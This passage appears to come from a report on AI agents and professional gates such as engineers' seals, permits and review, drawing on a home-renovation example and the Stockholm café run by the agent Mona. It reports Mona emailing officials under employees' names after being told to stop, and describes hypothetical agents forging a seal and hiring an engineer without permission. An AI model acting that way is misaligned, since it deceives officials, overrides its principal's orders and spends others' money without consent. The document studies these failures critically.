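The agent starts by looking up the local rules. The City of Santa Clara's *When is a California Licensed Professional Engineer or Registered Architect Required?*, revised in February 2026, says that anyone may design an interior alteration that does not affect the building's structure or safety. For structural alterations, an engineer or architect must prepare, stamp and sign the plans. The need for one therefore depends on whether the wall is load-bearing, meaning it holds up the floor above or part of the roof.

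| Step | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the rules and find any old plans of the house | Proceed | No gate applies, and a failed search does no harm |
| Find out how wide an opening she wants and what she can spend | Ask the principal | Only she can decide |
| Establish whether the wall is load-bearing | Prepare a draft and hold | Someone has to look, and people could get hurt if the agent guessed wrong |
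| Engage an engineer to visit | Ask the principal | The visit commits her money |
| Design the beam that will replace a load-bearing wall | Prepare a draft and hold | The city requires an engineer or architect |
| Apply for the permit | Prepare a draft and hold | The application has to wait for the stamped plans |
| Collect and compare builders' quotes | Proceed | She will see the comparison before she chooses |
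| Sign the building contract | Ask the principal | It binds her |
| Tell the builder to start demolition | Stop | Nobody has yet approved the work |

"Prepare a draft and hold" covers a good deal of work. Before the engineer's visit, the agent can gather the old plans, ask the homeowner for photographs of the wall and the rooms above it, and write a short request explaining what she wants. It should not call the wall "non-structural" in that request just because an old plan does. A previous owner may have changed the house since the plan was drawn, and the label could bias the engineer's inspection.

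For the beam, the agent can list measurements and compare possible layouts, but the engineer has to direct the design. In nearby Mountain View, the city's *Professional Design Limitations* requires the stamp and signature of the licensee responsible for preparing the plans.

If the engineer finds that the wall isn't load-bearing, the task becomes simpler. Santa Clara lets unlicensed people design non-structural alterations as long as they sign the plans. An agent can draw the plans, but the homeowner or her builder would presumably have to sign them.

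A wrong guess about the wall can also remove a later safeguard. Bellevue, Washington, requires a structural remodelling permit to replace a load-bearing wall with a beam, but a remodel without structural work needs only a permit with no plan review. If an agent wrongly described the wall as non-structural, the city would not review the plans.

Paperwork requirements also vary by place. In Colorado, Clear Creek County's *Building Submittal Checklist* (2024) requires a "wet stamp" (one in ink) on every structural page if the work removes or alters a bearing wall. An agent there should ask the engineer for paper copies rather than assume a digital seal will be accepted.

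The threshold rule applies to steps that no gate covers. Suppose the homeowner has agreed to the engineer's visit, and the agent is 98% sure that it read her calendar correctly. A wrong date would cost a $100 call-out fee. She would catch 90% of such errors, but interrupting her costs about $5. Asking would prevent only $1.80 of expected loss, so the agent should book the visit without checking again.

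Later the agent has to order a $2,000 beam that it cannot return. The engineer has specified the beam and the homeowner has approved the purchase, so the remaining risk is that the agent has copied the order wrongly. It is again 98% sure that it is right. The builder would charge $20 to compare the order with the stamped plans and would catch 90% of errors. This check would prevent $36 of expected loss, so the agent should ask for it. Asking the homeowner would cost less, but she may not know how to read a beam specification and so might miss any errors.

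Demolition is the only step marked "stop", because the engineer has not yet stamped the plans, the city has not issued the permit and the homeowner has not signed the contract. The agent can reopen the step once all three are done. If the builder then finds a post inside the wall that the plans do not show, the agent should stop again and go back to the engineer.

### When it is unclear whether a rule applies

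Santa Clara's handout is unclear about whether work on this house needs a licensed professional. It allows anyone to design a wood-framed family home of up to two storeys if the frame substantially follows the building code's conventional methods. But it also lists projects with structural alterations among those that need a licensed professional, and bars unlicensed people from designing any component that affects a building's safety. A new beam in a two-storey wooden house could seem to fall under both the exemption and the restrictions.

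An agent should settle this by asking the city's building division, whose email address and telephone number are in the handout, rather than by choosing the reading that saves its principal a fee. The building official may also require a professional for projects that are not on the list. The City of Sacramento's *Who May Prepare Plans* gives its own official a similar power, even where state law requires no licensed designer. An agent therefore cannot be sure of the answer from the statute alone. When it asks, it should describe the building as well as the work, because the answer can depend on the type of property and project, as it does under the City of San José's *Plans That Require an Architect or Engineer*.

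The threshold rule can help the agent decide whether to ask about a gate. Suppose it is 90% sure that the work needs no engineer. If it is wrong, the homeowner will have to pay $8,000 to open up the finished ceiling and redo the work. An official would correct 95% of such mistakes, so asking prevents an expected loss of $760. Waiting for the reply costs $50, so the agent should write to the building division. It need not ask whether painting the wall requires an engineer, because both the doubt and the likely loss are tiny. Once the official replies that an engineer is required, the calculation is no longer relevant, and the gate applies however sure the agent was.

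Until the reply comes, the agent should treat the step as reserved and get on with other work. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no approver is reachable, or when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. Anthropic, by contrast, intends its absolute prohibitions for flagrant cases and leaves unclear ones to Claude's judgement. IMDA's default suits reserved steps better, because asking a city official takes much less work than rebuilding a ceiling.

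### Emergencies

If the homeowner writes that her builder has already cut through the wall and the ceiling is sagging, the agent should first tell her to get everyone out and call the emergency services, before it works through any gates or calculations. Anthropic's constitution directs Claude to refer people to emergency services, or give basic safety information, whenever life is at risk, and companies that deploy Claude cannot instruct it otherwise.

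Even in an emergency, the agent does not have an engineer's authority, so it should not tell her that two props will make the room safe to enter. It can cancel the plasterer's visit that afternoon, because doing so is easy to reverse and keeps one more person out of the house. It can also find an engineer who answers urgent calls and prepare a summary of what happened.

Denying actions by default makes sense for a payment or a permit application, but stopping can do harm in an emergency. If every action needed approval, an agent could fail to warn the people upstairs because no supervisor was available to approve the message. Builders should therefore exempt warnings and calls for help from approval.

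An agent should not treat a deadline as an emergency. If the builder says he must start tomorrow or the homeowner will lose her place in his schedule, the delay may cost her money, but nobody is in danger. The agent can ask the engineer and the city whether they can move faster, but the builder still has to wait for the permit.

### The cost of asking too often

An agent that escalates everything wastes money and attention, though it may look safe. In the parts example, suppose the agent places 1,000 orders, each with a 99.5% chance of being right, so about five will be wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 costs $400,000 and prevents about $200,000 of losses, so the company would be better off without the reviews.

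Needless questions can also weaken the review of orders that do need checking. IMDA warns that people who receive too many alerts become tired of them. Tired reviewers may catch as few errors as the busy colleague did.

AI companies treat unnecessary check-ins as a failing. Anthropic's constitution lists checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the ways Claude can be unhelpful. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes settings that let users always allow an action, require approval for it or block it, and acknowledges that repeated prompts cause friction when a task involves dozens of actions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

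Approval settings can reflect these differences in risk. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without permission but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Users can relax the settings for a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site. The homeowner could similarly let her agent contact any builder but require it to ask before spending money, though she could not switch off the city's requirement for stamped plans.

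An agent can also ask better questions instead of fewer, for example by putting the width of the opening, the budget and the choice of engineer into one message with a recommendation for each. Wang and colleagues suggest letting agents withdraw a question if they find the answer before anyone replies. In their model, this can lower the total cost even though people answer more questions, because agents no longer have a reason to delay asking. They therefore advise against judging an agent solely by how rarely it asks. Rewarding this agent for asking less might lead it to stop asking about the wall.

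## Recognising the boundary does not authorise the agent to cross it

An agent that works out that the city's rules require an engineer for a wall still has no licence to design the beam, and no right to spend the homeowner's money on someone who has one. To get a valid seal, the agent needs four abilities: noticing the step reserved for an engineer, refraining from it, getting permission to involve an engineer, and obtaining the seal from that engineer.

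### Four abilities that can fail separately

Suppose the homeowner in Santa Clara has already told her agent to hire an engineer if the wall turns out to be structural. A suitable engineer is available, and the agent would never knowingly submit unsealed plans. The agent fails to call the engineer only because it believes an old drawing that mislabels the wall as a partition, and so doesn't recognise that the job needs one.

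A different agent knows that the beam needs an engineer's seal and has booked an engineer with the homeowner's approval. The engineer will finish on Friday, but the builder wants the permit application in by Wednesday, so the agent copies a seal from an older set of plans onto the new ones and submits them. The agent understood the rule and broke it anyway.

An agent can also obtain a valid engineer's seal without the homeowner's permission. It stops where it should, finds a Californian engineer, sends her photographs of every room and books a visit. The engineer does her job properly, but the homeowner never agreed to the $1,500 bill or to sharing photographs of her home, including her bedroom.

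Or the homeowner agrees to the visit and the agent waits for the result, but the engineer it chose is licensed only in Nevada. The city rejects the plans because that licence isn't valid there.

Noticing a reserved step depends mainly on knowledge. Santa Clara publishes its rules, so a model that reads and searches better will miss fewer of these steps. But reading cannot produce the homeowner's agreement to spend $1,500, her decision to let a stranger see her house, or the engineer's decision to take the job, because none of these exists until that person decides. Refraining from a reserved step also takes some knowledge, but a well-informed agent may still go ahead if it treats missing authority as an obstacle to work around. A more capable model may be better at working around obstacles, so improving at noticing reserved steps does not guarantee that it will improve at refraining from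 them or at getting people's agreement.

### The café in Stockholm

Since April 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the office shop described earlier, has run a café in Stockholm that shows this gap in a real business. The company signed the lease and put an agent called Mona in charge, at first using Google's Gemini model. In *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, Andon's co-founder, posting as lukaspetersson, said the aim was to show what AI can do and "where human judgment is still needed".

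In *The barista is human*, Brooks (2026) reports that Andon told Mona to try to make a profit, be friendly, work out operational details for itself and ask for any new tools it needed. Mona set up contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff. It hired two baristas, who take its instructions over the workplace messaging service Slack.

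Mona applied for the seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identity. It attached a sketch it had generated itself, although it had never seen the street outside the café. The police sent the sketch back for revision, according to Andon's own post, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

Mona probably had the authority to apply for the permit, since Andon had put it in charge of the café and a café needs a permit to put tables on the pavement. The missing BankID check does not prove this, because a responsible person may still need to be accountable for the answers on a form that doesn't check who is applying. Mona's mistake was to overlook that the sketch had to be based on an observation, which someone from Andon could have made by going outside with a phone and a tape measure.

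Mona made other plans without noticing that they needed someone physically present. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* reports that Mona invited job applicants to in-person interviews, which it had no way of attending. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery for which the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes.

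PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department under an Andon employee's name, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a human name. Andon told it to stop, but Mona did it again under a different colleague's name.

Mona had noticed, plausibly, that officials give more weight to a message from a person than to one from software. That was a good reason to ask a colleague to write, but Mona used an employee's name instead. PYMNTS mentions no rule requiring a particular person to send these emails, so Mona could perhaps have signed them itself and waited longer for an answer. The harm came from the false identity. An official who replied would think that the named employee knew about the application and supported it, and the employee might later have to explain statements they never made.

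More knowledge would not have prevented this, because the plan depended on knowing how officials treat people. It is less clear why Mona carried on after Andon's instruction. It may have read the order as covering only one colleague's name, or lost the order altogether. Hanna Petersson of Andon told Brooks that Mona forgets what it has bought once the record drops out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Either way, an instruction was not enough. An email tool that always identified the sender as an AI agent would probably have worked better, though Mona could still have typed a false name in the message.

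These emails date from the café's first weeks. By June, Andon had moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a barista told Nextgov/FCW that it had become much more likely to double-check things, so the current version may behave differently. Mona was still in charge in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the takings.

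### People who had not agreed to take part

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objects that experiments like this "steal time from people" who never joined them. The police had to deal with the sketch. Suppliers received several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona wanted to cancel or change an order. Willison thinks such experiments need human operators in the loop for outbound actions that affect other people.

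Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) defends putting agents into real businesses as a way to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. The café did expose a problem that a simulated licensing office might have missed, and human applicants presumably send the police bad drawings too. But neither point answers Willison's objection, which is about who agreed to bear the burden. Andon could agree to lose its own money, and by June Mona had lost almost 94% of its starting 300,000 kronor, but Andon could not agree on behalf of the police to deal with Mona's bad drawings.

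The baristas are somewhere in between. Mona's job advertisement opened by saying that an AI was doing the hiring, so they knew what they were applying for. But Mona often messages them outside working hours, which Brooks notes is frowned on in Sweden, and they did not obviously agree to that by taking the job.

Taken literally, Willison's remedy would require approval for every order of bread, because each one affects a bakery. Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* supports a similar but more practical rule. It treats drafting an external email as reversible and sending one as irreversible, and calls for stricter limits on the irreversible act. Andon could let Mona reorder bread from the café's usual wholesaler but require a person to approve anything addressed to a public authority or written in an employee's name. The employee would also have to agree to the use of their name.

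### What authority a principal can give

Agency law, the body of rules on acting for other people, helps to explain why Andon's broad instructions did not cover the alcohol emails. An agent has the authority its principal gave it, either expressly or by implication because the job requires it. Putting an agent in charge of a café implies permission to buy milk, and arguably to apply for a seating permit, but not to write as a colleague, because running a café does not require that. Once Andon had told Mona to stop, Mona could not have had implied authority to continue.

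A principal also cannot delegate a power it lacks. Only a licensed professional can seal the plans for the homeowner's beam, and she is not one. Even if she wrote "you may sign anything this project needs", her agent could not seal them, because the authority to do so comes from the state through an engineer's licence. She can, however, authorise the agent to hire a licensed engineer.

Even a principal who has the required standing may be unable to delegate it, as with Duncan's responsibility for the Hyatt walkways or a passport applicant's oath.

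A principal's later approval can generally make up for missing permission, but not for missing standing. If an agent books an engineer without asking, the homeowner can accept the booking afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the agent submits unsealed plans, they remain unsealed even if she approves the submission.

Agency law developed for people and companies, so it fits AI agents only by analogy, and the fit is worst when something goes wrong. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to pay for the damage, but Mona has nothing to pay with. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. The café's workers know who their employer is because Andon formally employs them, but an outsider who deals with an agent online may not know whom it acts for.

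*Law at the Speed of AI* calls this problem the "legal attribution gap". Current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that someone gave it access to a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent, what legal authority it acted under, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. An agent may therefore have a working password and payment card without permission to use either for the purpose at hand. Mona could submit a form on the police website, but this shows only that Mona had access.

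In the cases the paper cites, courts and tribunals looked for a responsible organisation behind the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In the same year, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was Workday itself, a company that a court can hold liable.

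Principals may therefore have to answer for acts they never authorised. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made further ones foreseeable, so a deployer cannot use an agent's unpredictability as an excuse. That argument draws largely on Australian and English cases, and Swedish courts may decide differently. Still, after Mona's first false email, Andon would have had trouble claiming that the next one was unforeseeable. The homeowner runs a similar but smaller risk. If she lets her agent negotiate from her email account, an engineer may reasonably believe that it has permission to book a visit. She might then owe the fee under the doctrine of apparent authority, which protects outsiders misled by a principal's own conduct.

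The paper proposes registering each agent to one or more identified people or companies, with software checking the agent's legal limits at the time of each act. The police would then have known whom to ring about the sketch, but registration would not have made the sketch accurate, and it cannot give a homeowner an engineer's licence. The paper also lists people outside the framework as a limitation, and a local engineer with a small practice may well be one of them.

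### The case for simply hiring someone

If an agent can identify the right engineer, making it wait for the homeowner's permission to hire that engineer might seem pointless. The homeowner wants the wall gone and will almost certainly say yes. Waiting for a reply could take several days, and engineers need to be involved early. The homeowner's approval doesn't add much safety either, since she knows nothing about beams, whereas the engineer can look at the job and refuse it. Online marketplaces, covered in the next section, are also making it easier for agents to hire people directly.

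Andon's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, goes further and declares, "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage" (Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*). This is partly right about reviewers, since tired ones miss errors, and at Andon's own café a human's order to stop did not work. But catching errors is only a small part of why an agent should ask the homeowner. The money and the house are hers, so she has the right to decide about them even if she is bad at spotting mistakes.

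She may also have reasons the agent cannot guess. She might have a cousin who is a structural engineer, or drop the project when she hears the fee. She might not want photographs of her home sent to strangers. The NSPE ethics board criticised Engineer A for a similar breach of a client's privacy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that tasks requiring a lot of sensitive background expose more private information, while tasks that need little background are easier to give to less trusted outsiders.

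In some places, an agent that hires an engineer on its own initiative could undermine the engineer's seal. Alabama requires the owner to approach the engineer's firm directly, and it is unclear whether a request from the owner's AI agent would count, especially if the owner did not know about it. An agent under pressure to finish also has a reason to prefer the engineer who asks the fewest questions, even though the homeowner needs a thorough one.

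The agent can avoid most of the delay without committing her to anything. It can find three licensed engineers, ask about their fees and free dates without giving her name or address, and send her a single message with a recommendation and one question to answer.

### When advance permission is enough

The argument for simply hiring someone becomes sound once the principal has agreed in advance. A company that manages two hundred flats has no wish to approve every visit by a roofer, and it can sensibly let an agent book them. It is only passing on a power to hire that it already has. The permission has to be specific enough for the agent, and preferably the software around it, to tell whether a particular booking falls within it. For the homeowner's wall, with invented figures, it might look like this:

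| Term | What the homeowner agrees to |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding out whether the kitchen wall is load-bearing |
| Person | A structural engineer licensed in California who has no tie to the builder |
| Money | One visit, and no more than $600 in total |
| Information | The old plans, and photographs of the kitchen and the room above it |
| Identity | The agent states that it is an AI acting for her and uses nobody else's name |
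| Duration | Until 30 June, or until she withdraws permission |
| Still needs her approval | The design contract and any further visit |

The spending limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery, according to PYMNTS. Delivery averaged about $11 an order, so a rule requiring approval for delivery charges above $20 would probably not have applied to any of them.

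A principal who withdraws permission should withdraw it for the whole type of act, and should do so in the tool where possible. "Stop writing as Anna" leaves every other colleague's name available, and an agent that reads it narrowly can repeat what Mona did. An agent's memory is also a poor place to keep a rule. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna, the agent at Andon's San Francisco shop, wrote an attendance policy, forgot it and had to be told to look it up before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. An agent can forget a $600 limit in the same way, so the limit belongs in the payment system.

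The person who gives permission must have the authority to give it. A site manager who can spend up to $500 without approval cannot authorise her agent to spend $5,000. This may be a common problem, because *Law at the Speed of AI* states that most organisations already have unapproved agents in use. An employee who installs such an agent may have no authority to let it hire anybody for the company.

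Limits can also get lost when one agent passes a job to another. The homeowner's agent might tell a booking agent to "find an engineer this week" and leave out the $600 limit. The booking agent does exactly as asked. *Intelligent AI Delegation* explains this with a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without examining them. It recommends that agents challenge an ambiguous request or ask a human to verify it. Sending the full terms with the request would remove much of the ambiguity.

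None of this binds the engineer, who has to agree to the job herself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites research that links stress and worse jobs to the software managing ride-hailing and logistics workers, and says that current methods for delegating from AI to people ignore those people's welfare. A homeowner's permission to book a visit does not allow the agent to message the engineer at midnight.

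Advance permission no longer applies when the job changes. Suppose the engineer charges $400 for a visit, then says she must return with someone to open the ceiling for another $150. The total is still under $600, but the homeowner agreed to only one visit and didn't agree to anyone cutting into her ceiling, so the agent has to ask her.

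## Handing the step to the right person and checking that the review was real

Once the homeowner in Santa Clara has agreed to pay for a visit, her agent still has to choose an engineer, send them the right material and wait for an answer. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss. A ten-second approval looks the same as one that took an hour, and a stamp from an engineer whose licence has lapsed looks valid unless someone checks the licence.

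### Choosing and checking the person

Before looking for a specific person, the agent should use the rule or missing fact that made it stop to work out what kind of person the step requires. For the wall, that is a structural engineer licensed in California. An agent that starts with whoever replies fastest may loosen the requirement to fit that person.

The agent should then check the licence with the body that issued it. An engineer's website may be out of date, and anyone can copy a licence number from an old drawing. The licensing board's register should show that the licence is active, covers this kind of work and is valid where the house stands. The agent also has to confirm that it is writing to the person in the register, for example by using an address from the register or the firm's own site instead of one from an unexpected email. If the register is offline, the agent should record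 the licence as unchecked.

An engineer with a valid licence may still have a conflict of interest, for example if she is the builder's sister. The agent should ask both the engineer and the homeowner about ties to the builder. It should also find out how the engineer is paid, since an engineer who is paid only if the plans go through has a reason to approve them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly recommends that anyone who oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its output.

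The tenant's agent should first send the lawyer only her name and her landlord's, so that the lawyer can check whether the firm already represents him. If the agent sends her whole story before that check, it may give her account of the dispute to the landlord's own lawyer.

### What to send

The agent should ask a question the reviewer can answer, such as asking an engineer "Is this wall load-bearing?", because "Please review the attached" leaves the reviewer to guess what they are approving. It should attach the original plans and photographs along with any summary, since a summary omits whatever the agent overlooked.

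*From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why originals matter in legal work. A reviewer can check a made-up citation against a database, but nothing in a draft points to an important case the AI missed. The paper concludes that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the work. An agent can reduce this problem by listing where it searched and what it did not check, though it cannot list gaps it did not notice.

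The agent should list assumptions separately from observed facts. It should also give a reason for the deadline, so that the engineer can tell whether a late answer would endanger someone or only annoy the builder.

It can also help if reviewers record their view before they see the agent's, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, because people are more likely to agree with an answer they have already read. The agent could put its guess about the wall in a separate file for the engineer to open after her inspection. This takes more of her time, so it makes more sense for a wall than for a routine order.

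Here is a short handover record for the wall, with invented details:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the wall between the kitchen and the living room load-bearing? |
| Person | Joan Pratt, structural engineer |
| Licence | Active in California and covers structural work; agent checked the board's register on 2 June |
| Conflicts | Pratt and the homeowner both report no tie to the builder |
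| Permission | Homeowner agreed on 1 June to one visit, up to $600 |
| Evidence sent | Plans from 1978; 14 photographs of the kitchen and the room above |
| Assumption | The plans show the house as first built |
| Not checked | The inside of the wall and ceiling; any changes since 1978 |
| Needed by | 12 June, so that builders can quote; a delay puts nobody at risk |
| On hold | Beam design and order, permit application, demolition |
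| Decision | Pratt visited on 10 June and found the wall load-bearing; her signed report is attached |
| Next | Ask the homeowner whether to engage Pratt to design the beam |

The decision entry should name the person who decided, link to exactly what they saw and include any conditions they set. If Pratt had written that a smaller opening would be safe provided a post in the garage is original, the agent could not shorten this to "smaller opening approved". It would have to keep the work on hold until someone suitable had examined the post.

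The hold should be in the software, because an agent can forget a note to itself. For example, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes how Agent2Agent, an open protocol for passing tasks between agents, lets a task wait in an "input-required" state and resume once an answer arrives. A developer would still need to check that the answer came from Pratt and that it resolved the question, since a reply such as "I'll look on Tuesday" would also count as input.

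### Where to find suitable people

The agent should usually start with the principal's own professionals. The homeowner may already know an engineer, and a patient's doctor has the patient's records and owes him a duty of care. The agent still has to check that the person is suitable for this step. A family solicitor may know nothing about evictions, and a professional who is an old friend may be reluctant to give bad news.

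A second channel is a service that lets an agent consult an expert the same way it calls a software tool. Harvard's Zitnik Lab offers one for ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI systems. In the lab's *Human Expert Feedback System*, an agent submits a question, a specialty and a priority, and the expert replies through a web page. The lab's example is a high-priority cardiology question about the recommended aspirin dose for elderly patients.

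That request does not identify a patient or a jurisdiction, so it suits a general question better than a decision about someone's treatment. The lab leaves staffing, consent and authorisation to whoever deploys the system, and in August 2026 it advised keeping deployments private because some of this work was unfinished. The agent can specify "cardiology" in its request, but whether a licensed cardiologist answers depends on whom the deployer has recruited and checked.

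For physical tasks, agents can use marketplaces such as RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026. According to Zhu and Cai, its interface lets an agent search for people, post a paid task, accept an applicant, inspect the evidence they send and release the payment. The same agent can choose the worker and judge the work, so nobody corrects a careless agent. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that some people also use the market for fraud and other abuse, so builders should restrict what their agents can post there.

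*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined what such listings ask for. The study took a snapshot of public listings on 31 May 2026 and kept 779 that advertised a task. All but one came from RentAHuman. Two people coded each listing independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

| What the listing asked for | Share of 779 listings |
|---|---:|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
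| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photo | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

These figures describe requests, so they do not show what workers sent or whether it was genuine, and the snapshot was not a random sample. Still, requests for a photo appeared in more than three times as many listings as requests for proof of location, which matters if an agent needs information about one particular roof.

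A photo without reliable information about its origin does not prove who took it, where or when. It may show the house next door or last year's repair, or it may be AI-generated. An agent can make an old photo harder to pass off as new by choosing a number after the worker accepts the job and asking for a photo of that number on a piece of paper beside the house number. Someone with editing software could still add the paper.

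RentAHuman profiles can carry an identity-verification badge, according to Mehta and Deshkumar. The badge can show at most that the platform matched an account to a person. It does not show that this person went to the house, understands roofs, or has no connection with the roofer. It also doesn't replace a licence, so an agent that needs an engineer should check the licensing board's register even if the marketplace lists "engineering" among the worker's skills.

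Agents shouldn't ask for every possible proof, because doing so burdens workers. YeckehZaare scored listings from 0 to 5 by how much they required workers to reveal or do, and 56.2% scored 4 or 5. The researcher devised the scale and workers have not validated it, but the concern about burden is reasonable. An agent checking a roof may need a dated photo from the street, but it has no obvious need for the worker's passport.

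Workers may also not know whom they are dealing with. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of 303 listings in February labelled the poster as human, although software had submitted at least 99 of them. A person may have been directing that software, but a worker could not tell from the label. An agent should state in the listing that it is an AI and name the principal it acts for, or a contact who is responsible for the job.

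Zhu and Cai reviewed research and technical specifications available by 31 August 2026 and found no general protocol for recruiting, paying, prioritising and verifying human work across institutions. Agent2Agent can pause a task and RentAHuman can pay someone, but neither verifies that the right person did the work properly. For now, each builder has to connect these systems and add the missing checks.

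### How a review becomes empty

A qualified person can approve an agent's work without really reviewing it. The simplest cause is lack of time. Suppose an agent at a clinic drafts 60 care plans a day, and a doctor needs 20 minutes to check each one against the patient's records. Checking them all would take 20 hours, but a doctor with six hours a day for the task can check only 18.

If the doctor approves all 60 plans anyway, she has six minutes for each. If she keeps to 20 minutes each, 42 plans are left over every day, and after five days the backlog is 210 plans, or 70 hours of work. A faster agent would make the backlog grow faster. To keep up, the clinic needs four doctors reviewing plans or an agent that produces fewer of them.

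Better tools can help a little. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for courts that must check debt claims before ruling against someone who has not responded. It tests each file against a list of legal requirements and cites the pages that support its recommendations. On the requirements that took the most searching, it cut reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%. If the clinic cut its review time by the full 34%, each plan would take about 13 minutes and the doctor could check 27 a day, which is still fewer than half.

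Human review without AI is a weaker standard than it may sound. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which a Los Angeles court had already granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

A reviewer also needs access to the evidence. A doctor who sees only the finished care plan cannot know that the agent missed an allergy in the patient's file. Even a reviewer with the file may not open it if that takes too much effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. A clinic should expect too many approvals if approving takes one click and rejecting means filling in a form.

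Some reviewers have no real power to refuse. Zhu and Cai point out that if an agent does something irreversible before it asks, the person is only being notified and has no control. Pressure at work can have a similar effect. If the clinic rewards its doctor for the number of plans she approves, each plan she sends back counts against her.

In the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that AI systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them. Her best example, though, is about workload. She cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded ChatGPT's answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A company that needs an independent human opinion can end up paying a person to pass on the opinion of another AI.

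### Experiments on deference to AI

Even people with time, evidence and authority may accept a system's output despite signs that it is wrong, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*. Most of the recent experiments on this bias in professionals involve doctors.

In 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this half scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who saw only correct recommendations. The adjusted difference was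 14 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial does not fully isolate the effect of deference because it had no group working without AI. The comparison group had correct advice, so part of the gap may reflect the correct advice that the other physicians did not get on three cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below baseline, so bad advice can do more harm than no advice.

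Experience protects reviewers only partly from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and made more mistakes than a clinic would probably tolerate, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary work.

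How an agent presents its answer can also affect whether a reviewer catches its mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 80.0% of assessments with the ranked list, compared with 30.6% with the diagnosis alone and 30.4% with the step-by-step reasoning.

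This experiment suggests that a ranked list can make people more likely to accept its first item, even though the format looks cautious because it admits other possibilities and resembles the way doctors think. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best overall accuracy, 12.2 percentage points above working without AI. But GPT-4 was also right more often in that format, and the advantage was not statistically significant on cases where it was equally accurate in every format. Builders should therefore test a format on their own reviewers before relying on it.

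Warnings may help. In a trial with 72 physicians, ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations were again deliberately wrong on three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic-light colour based on ratings from three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* found that physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, though the true effect could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9. A green light on a wrong answer might make matters worse, and language models sometimes make the same mistakes.

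In daily work, nobody tells reviewers that half the cases contain an error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted patient messages and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. That is close to the 30% assumed earlier for the busy colleague who glances at an order for parts.

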